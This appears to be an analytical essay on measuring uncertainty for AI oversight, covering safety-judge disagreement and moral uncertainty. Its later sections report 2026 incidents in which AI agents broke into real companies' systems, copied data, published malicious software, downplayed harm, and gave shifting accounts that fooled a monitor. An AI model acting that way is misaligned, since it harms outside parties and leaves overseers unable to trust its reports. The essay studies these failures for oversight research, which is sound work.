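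Unlike a missing backup, "judge" combines several sources: differing standards, bias (a judge may respond to something irrelevant, such as tone) and, in single verdicts, noise between runs. Repeating the question exposes the noise, but a strict standard and a steady bias look identical in the table. *Hidden Measurement Error* suggests recalibrating or removing a judge whose average is far from the others'. That is sensible if the judge is biased, but if it applies a defensible standard that the other two don't share, removing it settles a question of values without discussion.

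### Changing the standard on purpose

One way to separate the three is to keep the case fixed and change the written policy. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave judges a safety policy and records of what an agent had done, and asked for a verdict of safe or unsafe. They then reworded the policy without changing its meaning, for example by restructuring sentences or moving the exceptions to the front, and three annotators had to agree that the meaning was unchanged. In another test, they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks. They also reran identical prompts to measure the noise.

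| Judge | Verdicts that change on a plain rerun | Extra changes from equivalent rewrites | Changes from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

The columns correspond roughly to noise, bias from wording, and the standard itself. When the policy became more lenient, all but one of the changed verdicts went from unsafe to safe, as they should. For every judge, the real policy change changed more than four times as many verdicts as the equivalent rewrites did. These figures support a milder conclusion than that of Weng and colleagues, who say judges react about as strongly to cosmetic rewrites as to real changes of policy. The judges do respond to the policy's content, but they also react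 to things that should not matter. Adding version numbers and review notes to the policy changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, mostly toward "unsafe".

Weng and colleagues also sorted the changed verdicts by whether there was a good reason for the change. For the four smaller judges, 53% to 72% of the changed verdicts were explainable, because the case was ambiguous or the rewrite had shifted the policy's emphasis. Another 18% to 43% were unreasonable, meaning that the judge gave a clear case a different verdict under an equivalent policy. The upper figures may be too high, since some rewrites moved an exception to the front, which can make it more prominent. Without those rewrites, the range is 15% to 34%. But half of the cases in this analysis were ambiguous by design, compared with about 10% of the dataset they came from, so in ordinary use a larger share of the changes would probably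 fall on clear cases.

"Unreasonable" changes also have two causes, noise and sensitivity to wording, which need different remedies. GPT-5.6-sol, the one large judge, had 31% unreasonable changes, but equivalent rewrites changed its verdicts no more often than plain reruns did. Its problem is noise, which taking the majority verdict over several runs would reduce. Gemini 3 Flash hardly varied between reruns but was sensitive to wording, so correcting for this would require running it with several wordings of the policy.

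This test doesn't show why two judges with the same policy disagree. Pairs of judges gave the same verdict on 63% to 88% of cases. Some of the disagreement may be error, and some may come from each judge applying its own standard where the policy doesn't give one.

### Judges with different definitions of safety

In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six judges to rate responses on six criteria, including whether the response was safe, whether it refused and whether it gave enough warnings. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

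For prompts about violence and similar harms, the judges' agreement on the English responses had an alpha of 0.60 for safety and 0.90 for refusal. For advice and automated decisions in fields such as finance, the alpha for safety was −0.04. The judges gave matching answers 74% of the time in this category only because most of them rated nearly every response safe. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of these responses unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice at all. Its ratings were fairly consistent when the same response was paraphrased (an alpha of 0.65), which suggests that it was applying a standard rather than varying at random.

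Some of the disagreement came from inconsistency rather than different standards. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the Hindi translation of one response unsafe because it lacked warnings, but rated the English original safe although it lacked them too. Narrower questions didn't always produce agreement either. The alpha was only 0.13 on whether the financial and similar advice carried enough warnings, perhaps because "enough" also depends on the judge's standards. Asking whether the advice carried any warning would be closer to a question of fact.

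### Human raters disagree too

Experts do not share a standard either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies to invented mental-health messages, after a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales. Across eight criteria, differences between the replies accounted for 9% to 30% of the variance in ratings, and the rest came from disagreement and error. The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies concerning suicide than about those concerning attention deficit disorder, where the clinical guidance is less prescriptive.

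The psychiatrists agreed least on whether a reply made the AI's limits clear. One of them gave 92% of the replies a 2 out of 5. Of the 170 replies that a colleague gave a 4, this psychiatrist gave 163 a 2. In an interview, the strict rater explained that a reply earned high marks only if it reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not to a professional. The colleague thought it was enough for a reply to suggest professional help without posing as therapy. The two would presumably agree on whether a given reply contains the reminder. If the form had included that as a separate question, they would have disagreed only about whether the reminder is required.

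The ratings for how severe a harm could be and how likely it was had a correlation of 0.91, which makes it hard to split harm into facts and values afterwards. The raters seem to have formed one overall impression of risk and used it for both ratings. In the database example, that would be like giving the same number for V as for the chance that the database is live and has no backup, and no later analysis could recover the two separate judgments.

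With only three raters, chosen for their different backgrounds, the study can't show how common such splits are. People's accounts of their own reasoning may also be rationalizations, as Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, point out. Their method instead infers each rater's rules from the ratings. A language model marks which concepts appear in a conversation, such as a false claim or a change of subject, and a simple program finds combinations of concepts that predict when the rater says "unsafe". They applied it to 350 conversations that 123 people had rated, and distinguish three causes of disagreement:

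- Some raters marked a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, although the task was to rate the model's reply. They needed better instructions.
- Some thought it unsafe for a model to change the subject instead of correcting the user. The policy didn't cover this, so its authors had to clarify it.
- Some groups had different priorities. Raters with a college degree objected to a reply suggesting tea for a cough, while those with less education accepted it. Oesterling and colleagues recommend deliberation here.

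Only the last is openly about values, but clarifying a policy usually means choosing between values too, as Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge. The inferred rules are rough, and in tests on language-model judges they reproduced 71% to 83% of the labels. Group differences are also a crude guide to what an individual thinks. According to *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026), earlier research found that raters' moral values and individual habits predict their safety labels better than demographics do, but data on them is expensive to collect.

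### The scale of V

In the database example, V was one more source with two equally likely values, 1 and 3. Suppose a reviewer now insists that a serious loss deserves a 9. Nobody has learned anything about the database, but all the indices change:

| | V is 1 or 3 | V is 1 or 9 | V is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 1 | 8.69 | 0.19 × V² |
| First-order index, P and F | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
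| Total index, P and F | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| First-order index, V | 0.06 | 0.12 | – |
| Total index, V | 0.25 | 0.46 | – |

The total index of V nearly doubles, from 0.25 to 0.46. When V is fixed at any value, P and F each have a total index of two thirds, because V then multiplies every score by the same amount.

Changing the estimated chance of a missing backup would also change the indices, but records of past backups could show whether the new estimate was better. It is much less clear what could show that 9 is better than 3. The reviewer who chose 9 might really believe the loss is three times as bad as others think, or might just be used to a ten-point scale.

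### Putting probabilities on standards

Philosophers have studied this problem as moral uncertainty, or uncertainty about basic moral principles. *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reviews the debate. On one prominent view, a person should assign each moral theory a probability and choose the action with the highest expected "choiceworthiness", where an action's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for doing it. Averaging over V in the database example applied the same method to standards.

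The main argument for this approach is that it accounts for how wrong an action might be. Suppose the agent knows that the database is live and has no backup, and that holding off would do a harm of 2. It assigns 51% probability to a standard under which deleting the database does a harm of 1, and 49% to one under which it does a harm of 9. An agent that followed only the likelier standard would delete the database. But the expected harm of deleting it is 0.51 × 1 + 0.49 × 9 ≈ 4.9, so the agent should hold off. Following the likelier standard also makes the decision depend on how finely someone divides the standards. If the 51% were split roughly evenly between two slightly different lenient standards, the strict one would become the likeliest.

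The philosophers Weatherson, Harman and Hedden reject the whole approach. They hold that what people ought to do depends on which moral principles are true, not on what they believe about those principles. An overseer can't do much with that advice because it can't find out the true value of V.

The problem of comparing scales between theories is harder to avoid. If one engineer scores the loss as 1 and the delay as 0.8, and another scores them as 3 and 2.4, they agree about every choice between deleting and waiting, so it is doubtful that they hold rival standards. But if an analyst copies only the 1 and the 3 into the harm score, V will appear to be a source of uncertainty.

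The simplest remedy is to find something both sides value equally. If both engineers state how many hours of delay they would accept to avoid the loss, their answers are in the same unit, provided they agree on how bad an hour of delay is. This works for modest disagreements within one company. According to the encyclopedia, it helps little in comparing, for example, a utilitarian theory with a Kantian one.

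*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) proposes a more general remedy, rescaling every theory's scores to have the same variance. This is meant to give each theory equal influence before it is weighted by its probability. An overseer who applied it to one deletion would get a useless answer, because it would remove V as a source of uncertainty. The harm score has a standard deviation of 0.43 when V is 1 and 1.30 when V is 3, and dividing each set of scores by its own standard deviation makes the two sets identical. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues rescale across all the decisions a person might face. They reject rescaling within a single decision, partly because it can lead to choosing A over B, B over C and C over A.

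A company could approximate this by having every reviewer score the same list of past incidents. If one reviewer gives lost rows a 1 and leaked passwords a 5, and another gives them 3 and 15, rescaling shows that they agree. A third who gives them 3 and 5 takes lost rows more seriously relative to leaked passwords, and rescaling preserves that difference. The result depends on the incidents chosen. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, written by a collaborator of Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, reports that the group's search for a principled method in a certain sense failed, and that no acceptable method is immune to lying. For example, a team that wanted its own database protected could exaggerate its score for lost rows.

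Even if everyone uses the same scale, a tiny probability of an extreme standard can dominate the result. For example, a 1% chance that the loss counts as 1,000 contributes 10 to its expected value, while the dispute between 1 and 9 can change it by at most 8. Some standards also have no scale. A rule such as "never delete a customer's records without written consent" forbids the action without specifying how bad it would be.

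How to interpret V's index also depends on what the probabilities mean. *Accounting for Context* (2026) treats the weight of each ethical theory as a proxy for the share of people who support it. It then adjusts the weights to the situation, since theories that judge actions by their consequences do badly when there is little time to work those out. On this reading, a 60–40 split over V accurately describes a population. There is no hidden answer for a check to reveal, so V's index can no longer be interpreted as "the variance that learning V would remove".

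### Reporting each standard separately

The alternative is to keep V out of the mixture. An analyst computes the shares of the factual sources once for each standard, and someone with the authority to choose the standard chooses it. One reason to do this is accountability. An engineer who sets V to 2 because it lies between 1 and 3 has made company policy in a line of code that the database's owner may never see.

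In the database example, separate reports would be easy to read. The harm is a product, so P and F have the same shares under every standard. When an action can do harm in more than one way, the standards can disagree about which facts matter. Suppose an agent wants to move customer records to a new server. The move has a 50% chance of losing some records and, independently, a 50% chance of exposing records to outsiders. One standard gives a loss 3 points and an exposure 1, and the other does the reverse.

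| Share of the variance | Loss counts 3, exposure 1 | Loss counts 1, exposure 3 | Both standards, equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will records be lost? | 90% | 10% | 40% |
| Will records be exposed? | 10% | 90% | 40% |
| Interactions with the standard | – | – | 20% |

The mixed analysis ranks the two questions equally, although each standard makes one of them nine times as important as the other. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings has the same fault: Jafari and colleagues complain that the average may match no expert's judgment. The choice of standard has a first-order index of 0 here, so ranking by that index would put it last. But settling the standard first would let a single check remove 90% of the variance instead of 40%.

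Defenders of probabilities can reply that the mixed column is correct for an overseer who has to check something before anyone has chosen a standard. They can also object that separate reports don't settle what the agent should do when nobody is available to ask, and that ten standards would produce ten reports. The "factual" shares also depend on values, because somebody had to decide whether a week-old copy counts as a usable backup.

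When an action is awaiting approval, it is better to start with separate reports, because they show whether the dispute affects the choice. Sometimes every standard leads to the same choice, so nobody has to settle the dispute. Probabilities are more useful for deciding what the agent should do when no one is available to choose.

### What it means to resolve a value judgment

Resolving V usually means that people decide how to proceed, and they can do so in several ways.

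The most direct way to settle the disagreement is a ruling on the case at hand. If the database's owner rules that the loss counts as 3, V no longer contributes variance, but the total variance still rises from 1 to 1.69 because the stricter standard makes the remaining doubt about P and F matter more. The reviewer who argued for 1 may still disagree, and the next case may need another ruling.

A policy settles a whole class of cases in advance, as Anthropic did when it rated deleting rows from a live database 7 out of 10. The results from Weng and colleagues are encouraging, since judges changed their verdicts in the right direction when the policy changed. They also suggest testing a policy by rewriting it without changing its meaning and seeing which verdicts change. If verdicts on clear cases change, the fault lies with the judge or the wording. If judges consistently disagree on a case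 the policy doesn't mention, the people who wrote the policy probably need to decide it.

Voting needs no common scale if people vote on the action itself, but it ignores how strongly they feel. Suppose three reviewers score the harm of losing a live database with no backup as 1, 2 and 9, and the harm of holding off is 3. Two of the three would vote to delete the database, but the average score of 4 favors holding off. Majority votes can also repeatedly overrule the same minorities. Oesterling and colleagues found that, for most demographic groups, there were rules that identified conversations the group considered unsafe and the majority considered safe.

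They suggest adding those groups' rules to the majority's, so that a response counts as unsafe if any group's rules flag it. This cautious default has a long history. In the seventeenth century, Jansenist theologians argued against the more permissive Jesuits that people should avoid any action with even a small probability of being wrong. But refusing to act can also be wrong. One of the psychiatrists warned that a perfectly safe reply can be so cold that the person closes the chat and never tries again. On that view, a rule that blocks whatever anyone objects to would itself do harm. A cautious default suits an agent about to delete a database, which can usually wait for its owner to rule on V, but a chatbot answering someone in crisis has to reply at once, so its developers need to have chosen the standard beforehand.

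## The 2026 Claude incidents: testing which judgment drives an action

A policy on harm makes no difference if the agent's action doesn't depend on its judgment of harm. The same goes for its judgments of fact, perception and what the user meant. One way to test this is to change the evidence for one judgment and rerun the agent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports such tests on models that had broken into real companies' systems during security exercises.

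In each exercise, the model had to find a piece of information hidden on a fictional company's computers. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The prompt also set no limits on where the model could look, and the models ran without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in the released versions. There were four incidents:

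- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional one. It copied user data and, in the most aggressive run, deleted an account.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. It then used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An unreleased research model broke into an unrelated company's system, but stopped after recognizing that the company was real.
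- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outsider's machine after trying and failing to abandon its task.

The two judgments that matter most here are whether the target is real and whether the model has permission to attack it. An attack on a simulated company harms nobody, and a real company may have agreed to be tested.

### Rerunning the model on edited evidence

Resampling means rerunning a model from a fixed point in a record of its work. Anthropic used it on the first three incidents, in these steps:

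1. Choose a point in the record, usually just before a harmful action.
2. Edit what the model has seen so that the evidence on one judgment changes.
3. Run the model many times from that point. If a run lasts several turns, another Claude model makes up the computer's responses, so nothing reaches a real system.
4. Have a language model grade whether each run takes the action, and compare the rate with that of unedited runs.

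If the rate changes, the action depends on the edited evidence, whatever reasons the model gives. The method's main weakness is that the rest of the record, including the model's own steps toward the attack, stays the same, so the model may simply continue what it was doing.

### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

With Opus 4.7, the researchers added evidence either that the company was real or that the model had no permission:

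| What they added | Only read data | Changed data, scanned or tried to bypass a login | Any action against the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| A record of a years-old business | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| A notice that access was not permitted | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| An operator's note prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The notice cut the rate of action by two thirds, while the evidence of a real business made almost no difference. The percentages are all multiples of 1/48, so each row probably represents 48 runs. If so, the margin of error on each comparison is nearly 20 percentage points. The notice's effect is far larger, but a modest effect of realism could have gone undetected.

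The realism test also only added evidence that the company was real. When asked whether the company was real, the model answered "yes" 89% of the time and was otherwise unsure, so the added record gave it little new information. The test shows that more proof of a real company would not have stopped the model, but it doesn't show what the model would have done if the company had looked fake.

The model's written reasoning repeatedly described the website and its users as real, but raised ownership or permission in only 1.5% of reruns. An overseer who relied on that reasoning to list the sources would have left out permission, which had the largest measured effect. Asking the model directly helped only if the question was specific. It answered "yes" 75% of the time when asked whether it was authorized, but when asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's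 live system, it conceded every time that it did not have permission.

These rates also give a variance index for the action itself. Suppose the notice is equally likely to be present or absent. The two action rates, 69% and 23%, have a variance of 0.05, and the total variance of a yes-or-no action with that average rate is 0.25. The notice therefore has a first-order index of 0.21. The same calculation for the business record gives less than 0.001. The remaining variance comes from differences between runs with identical evidence.

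### Mythos 5 and doubts that changed nothing

Mythos 5 usually wrote that everything it touched was part of a simulation. The researchers reran it from two points, one where it was exploring the network and one where it was about to commit to publishing the package. They edited the computer's responses to look more like the real internet or more like a simulation.

At the second point, the model said the target might be real in about 11% of runs without evidence of the real internet and 88% with it. It acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs either way. At the earlier point, it did so in 74% to 89% of runs, regardless of the evidence. If the original and realistic versions are equally likely, the edit at the second point explains 59% of the variance in whether the model expresses doubt and almost none of the variance in whether it acts.

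Realism did have some effect, though. When the researchers added a line saying outright that the host was live on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route. In 22% of those runs, it looked for a simulated way to publish it instead. Perhaps the model was willing to act whenever it was less than certain. If so, how much realism matters depends on how often the model can be certain. If one record in twenty contained the outright statement, and the model acted 45% of the time without it, the statement would explain 4% of the variance in whether the model acted. If half the records contained it, the figure would be 29%.

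The researchers also inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents. Overseers testing an agent's response to a warning should therefore let it run for several turns, because its immediate reaction may not last.

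In later tests on a fully simulated internet, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. In every one of those harmful runs, it had described the systems, or the people on them, as fake, which this time was correct. The edited reruns matter because this pattern alone doesn't show that the belief drove the action. The pattern could also arise if the model writes whatever permits the action it is going to take.

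### The research model: realism and a way out

Realism did affect the unreleased research model's behavior. The researchers reran it from the point where it had recognized a real company and stopped. It backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of these runs, so it had stopped the first time partly by luck. When the researchers replaced the company's details with obviously fake ones, it never backed off.

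They also wrote the first words of the model's reasoning. The model backed off every time the opening called the situation real and continued every time it called the situation simulated. A neutral opening raised the rate from 5.5% to 14%, which suggests that inserting text can change behavior whatever the text says, so anyone who edits an agent's reasoning needs a neutral insertion as a control.

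This test changes the model's conclusion, whereas the Mythos 5 test changed the evidence and let the model draw its own conclusion. Comparing the two results is therefore not a fair way to judge how much realism mattered to each model.

The research model's actions also depended on whether it could stop, which is separate from facts about the target and from permission. When the researchers gave it a command for ending the task without penalty if the environment had failed, it used the command in every run within four turns of losing its original target. Without the command, it looked for other targets. Even when the researchers showed it only unambiguous evidence of the real internet, it left the real systems alone but always searched for simulated ones to attack. Analyzing its doubts about whether the environment was real would not have revealed how much its actions depended on being able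 to stop.

### Reading the same evidence without the history

The researchers also tested whether Mythos 5 could recognize the real internet. They showed each response the computer had given during the incident, on its own, to a fresh copy of the model. The fresh copies judged 79% of the responses to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly labeled 1% of them as real and 72% as simulated, and had not addressed the question for the rest.

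Part of this gap may have an innocent explanation. The researchers asked the fresh copies directly, while the original model only sometimes raised the question itself. The original model had also read a prompt saying it had no internet access, which was a legitimate reason to suspect a simulation. But a reasonable suspicion should weaken as contrary evidence accumulates. Suppose the model starts with a 1% chance that the internet is real and then sees ten independent signs, each twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Together they multiply the odds by about 1,000, raising the probability to 91%.

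The signs are not fully independent, because a perfect replica of the internet would produce them all. The research model concluded that it was using such a replica. While deliberating, it labeled 31% of the evidence as real, while a separate copy labeled 66% of the same evidence that way. When the researchers replayed the deliberation, the model concluded in 75% of the replays that the internet was simulated.

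Mythos 5's answers also changed during the run. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88% of its answers to follow-up questions. By action 250 of nearly 1,900, that share had fallen to about 15%, and it later dropped almost to zero. It rose to about 40% after the software condensed the model's history into a summary for the second time. A summary adds no new evidence about the internet, so the rise suggests that the accumulated history had been affecting the answers.

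Biased reasoning can also mislead an overseer. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads records of past runs. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when the records included the model's reasoning, and about 50% when the reasoning was removed. But removing the reasoning isn't a general solution, because the same monitor would probably have missed the research model's attack if that model had not written about the harm it was causing.

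### Weak signs of hidden doubt

Mythos 5 may have had doubts that it did not write down. The researchers looked for such doubts with two tools that read a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it produces text. One tool measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word. When the model wrote that its surroundings were simulated, the pattern for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" appeared at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in similar text.

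The other tool, a natural language autoencoder, turns activations into a written description. The model's reasoning referred to the environment as simulated at 234 actions. For 44 of these, the description indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text indicated this.

The researchers call this evidence inconclusive, and I would give it little weight. The autoencoder can produce false descriptions. It also described some of the model's answers as building a justification for continuing, but the model did argue in those answers that the environment was simulated, so the description may only summarize the text. Even if the doubts are genuine, neither tool gives a probability that an overseer could use in a calculation.

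Answers to follow-up questions give more direct grounds for suspicion. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the question was described as a private note that the operators would not read, and in 13% otherwise. When it admitted a small chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7%. At least one of the conflicting answers must have misreported the model's view, but it isn't clear from the answers which one did.

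### The July explanation and its withdrawal

Anthropic's first account of the incidents, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026), relied heavily on what the models had written. It attributed the incidents mainly to the models' false belief that real systems were part of the exercise, which they held because they had been told they had no internet access. Anthropic judged this to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its developers intend. The company was also somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped by itself.

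By August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, as well as the security failure. The September assessment withdrew the July explanation. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed based only on what the model said it believed. When the researchers replayed the same moment, the research model seldom stopped, which also weakened the encouraging part of the July account.

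Anthropic nevertheless says that it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them, and that it is less certain about resampling. Its caution is understandable, since the edited records may seem unnatural to the model and the researchers could not check all of the grading by hand. They have more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single rate. But I think resampling is better evidence of which judgment an action depends on, because it changes the evidence for a judgment and observes the action, while written reasoning led the company to the wrong explanation in July.

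The results also come from only a few records in which the instructions were to break into something, and the main Mythos 5 test used just two points in one record. Newer models did better in most of the same situations, though Opus 5 almost never held back at the point where the research model had begun attacking its neighbors.

Anthropic signed an agreement for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, to investigate the incidents for at least eight weeks, with access to staff and further records. METR had published no findings on the incidents by early December 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a separate METR assessment, published in October, of a report that Anthropic wrote in August, and it relies on that report alone.

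### Confidence that predicts what the model will do

A model's stated confidence may reflect its readiness to act more than its chance of being right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested this with exam and trivia questions. A model answered a question and rated its confidence. Later, it saw its answer again and chose either to give it to a user or to say "I don't know". The model had no information about the second stage when it rated its confidence.

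Across eight models and a range of tests, a model's stated confidence predicted its later decision better than it predicted whether its answer was correct. The AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.16 higher on average for the decision. For four models that reason at length before answering, this held in 15 of 16 comparisons. The probabilities the models assigned to the answer options showed no such gap on average.

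The gap alone could be misleading, because it would also appear if stated confidence were an honest but noisy estimate of correctness and the model withheld every answer below a certain confidence. Confidence would then predict the decision perfectly but correctness only roughly. To rule this out, Kumaran took four models that answered without reasoning at length and removed the part of stated confidence that the option probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). If stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder should have predicted neither.

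The internal evidence supports the same conclusion. In Gemma 4, an open-weight model, activations recorded just after the answer were better at predicting the later decision (AUROC of about 0.94) than correctness (about 0.66). Adding an activation pattern associated with stated confidence shifted the later decisions.

The study did not test agents, and answering an imaginary user is much less serious than attacking a company. The option probabilities are also a poor guide to the uncertainty of models that reason at length, so the evidence is weaker for them. Still, the finding fits the record of Mythos 5, which acknowledged less possible harm as it got further into its plan. If stated confidence works this way in agents, an agent will report the least doubt when it is most set on acting, which is when an overseer most needs an independent estimate.

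### What this means for variance indices

Variance indices take probabilities as inputs, and the easiest way to get them is from an agent's stated beliefs. Suppose the harm score is 1 if the target is real and the model has no permission, and 0 otherwise. In one follow-up exchange, Mythos 5 gave a 5% chance that its target was real. If we assume an independent 50% chance that it has no permission, the chance of harm is 2.5% and the variance of the score is 0.024. The researchers then asked why it was proceeding, and it lowered its estimate to between 1% and 2%. At 1.5%, the variance is 0.007, so the apparent uncertainty fell by about 70% even though the question provided no evidence.

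This does not change the ranking of the sources. Realism has a first-order index of about 0.5 and a total index above 0.97 at either estimate, so the analysis would correctly lead an overseer to check whether the target is real. But if the reported chance of harm is 1% or 2%, the overseer might never run the analysis.

Opus 4.7's answers about permission depended heavily on how the researchers asked. In one reply, it put the chance that it was authorized at 95%, leaving 5% for an unauthorized attack. In other runs, the researchers asked it to choose among explanations of what the system was, and it gave an average probability of 25% to the explanation that it was a real company with no connection to the exercise. If the company is certainly real, the variance of the harm score is 0.05 with the first figure and 0.19 with the second.

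Sources other than the agent's own account can provide better inputs for the indices. An overseer could show the evidence to fresh copies of the model, as the researchers did, or consult records such as a signed agreement to be tested. The indices would then describe the overseer's uncertainty, which matters when choosing a check.

The result of the check still has to affect the action. With Mythos 5, an overseer who found strong signs of a real network and passed them back to the model would have changed little besides what the model wrote. The overseer would have had to block the action, or at least tell the model outright that the target was real.

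### Changing realism and permission together

Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.7 changed one judgment at a time, which can miss interactions, as in the database example. They included no version in which the company looked fake. The table shows two invented ways to fill in that missing row, next to the measured rates:

| | No notice | Notice that access is not permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Company looks real (measured) | 69% | 23% |
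| Company looks fake, first possibility | 69% | 23% |
| Company looks fake, second possibility | 69% | 69% |

In the first case, the model obeys the notice whether or not the company is real, so realism has a total index of 0. In the second, it obeys the notice only if the company is real and otherwise treats it as part of the fiction. If all four combinations are equally likely, realism's total index is two thirds of the variance between conditions, the same as permission's. This matters for safety because a model of the second kind could reason its way out of a prohibition by concluding that the company is fake.

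A full design would need only four conditions, the same number the researchers ran. It would also need the probability of each combination, and the factors are probably correlated, since a real company is more likely than a fake one to post a notice against intruders.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) came closer to a full design in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They investigated a separate incident, in which AISI had deliberately given the models internet access. Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. According to AISI (2026), the attempt caused no real-world harm.

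The researchers reran the model from a summary of its work just before the attack, adding random combinations of up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With about four statements added, Mythos 5 stated more often than not, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. Adding a further section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" prevented the attack in 22 of 25 runs.

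Models other than Mythos 5 also showed this gap between answers and actions. Six of the seven models tested, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question, since the gap was clear in only three models, all from Anthropic, when Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real.

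They averaged the results by the number of additions, so their figures don't show which statements changed the answers or whether some worked only in combination. Testing every combination of 16 statements would take 65,536 conditions, but a random sample is enough to estimate the effect of each statement and each pair. The attacks can't be analyzed this way. Although Mythos 5's answers varied a great deal, its attack rate did not change with the number of additions, so there was no variance in its behavior to divide among the statements.
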